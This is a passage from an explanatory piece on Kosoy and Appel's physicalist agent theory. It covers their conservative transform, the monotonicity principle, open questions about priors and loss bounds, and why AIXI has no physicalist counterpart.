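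This resembles the easy escape that Kosoy and Appel mentioned, and it has the drawback they described. Suppose the agent concludes from the dark lamp that the suffering program isn't running, and a closer look then reveals a faint glow inside the casing that depends on the program's output. Under the original transform, the agent had always allowed for this, so the discovery only narrows its beliefs, whereas under the conservative one it contradicts them. Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still expresses a limit on learning in the new version, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

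Neither version supplies everything that Yudkowsky found missing from the updateless proposal. Kosoy and Appel recommend a prior that favours simple hypotheses but leave finding a natural one to future work. Their paper proves no bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns. AIXI also has no obvious physicalist counterpart, because a physicalist agent needs finite source code to find itself and AIXI has none.
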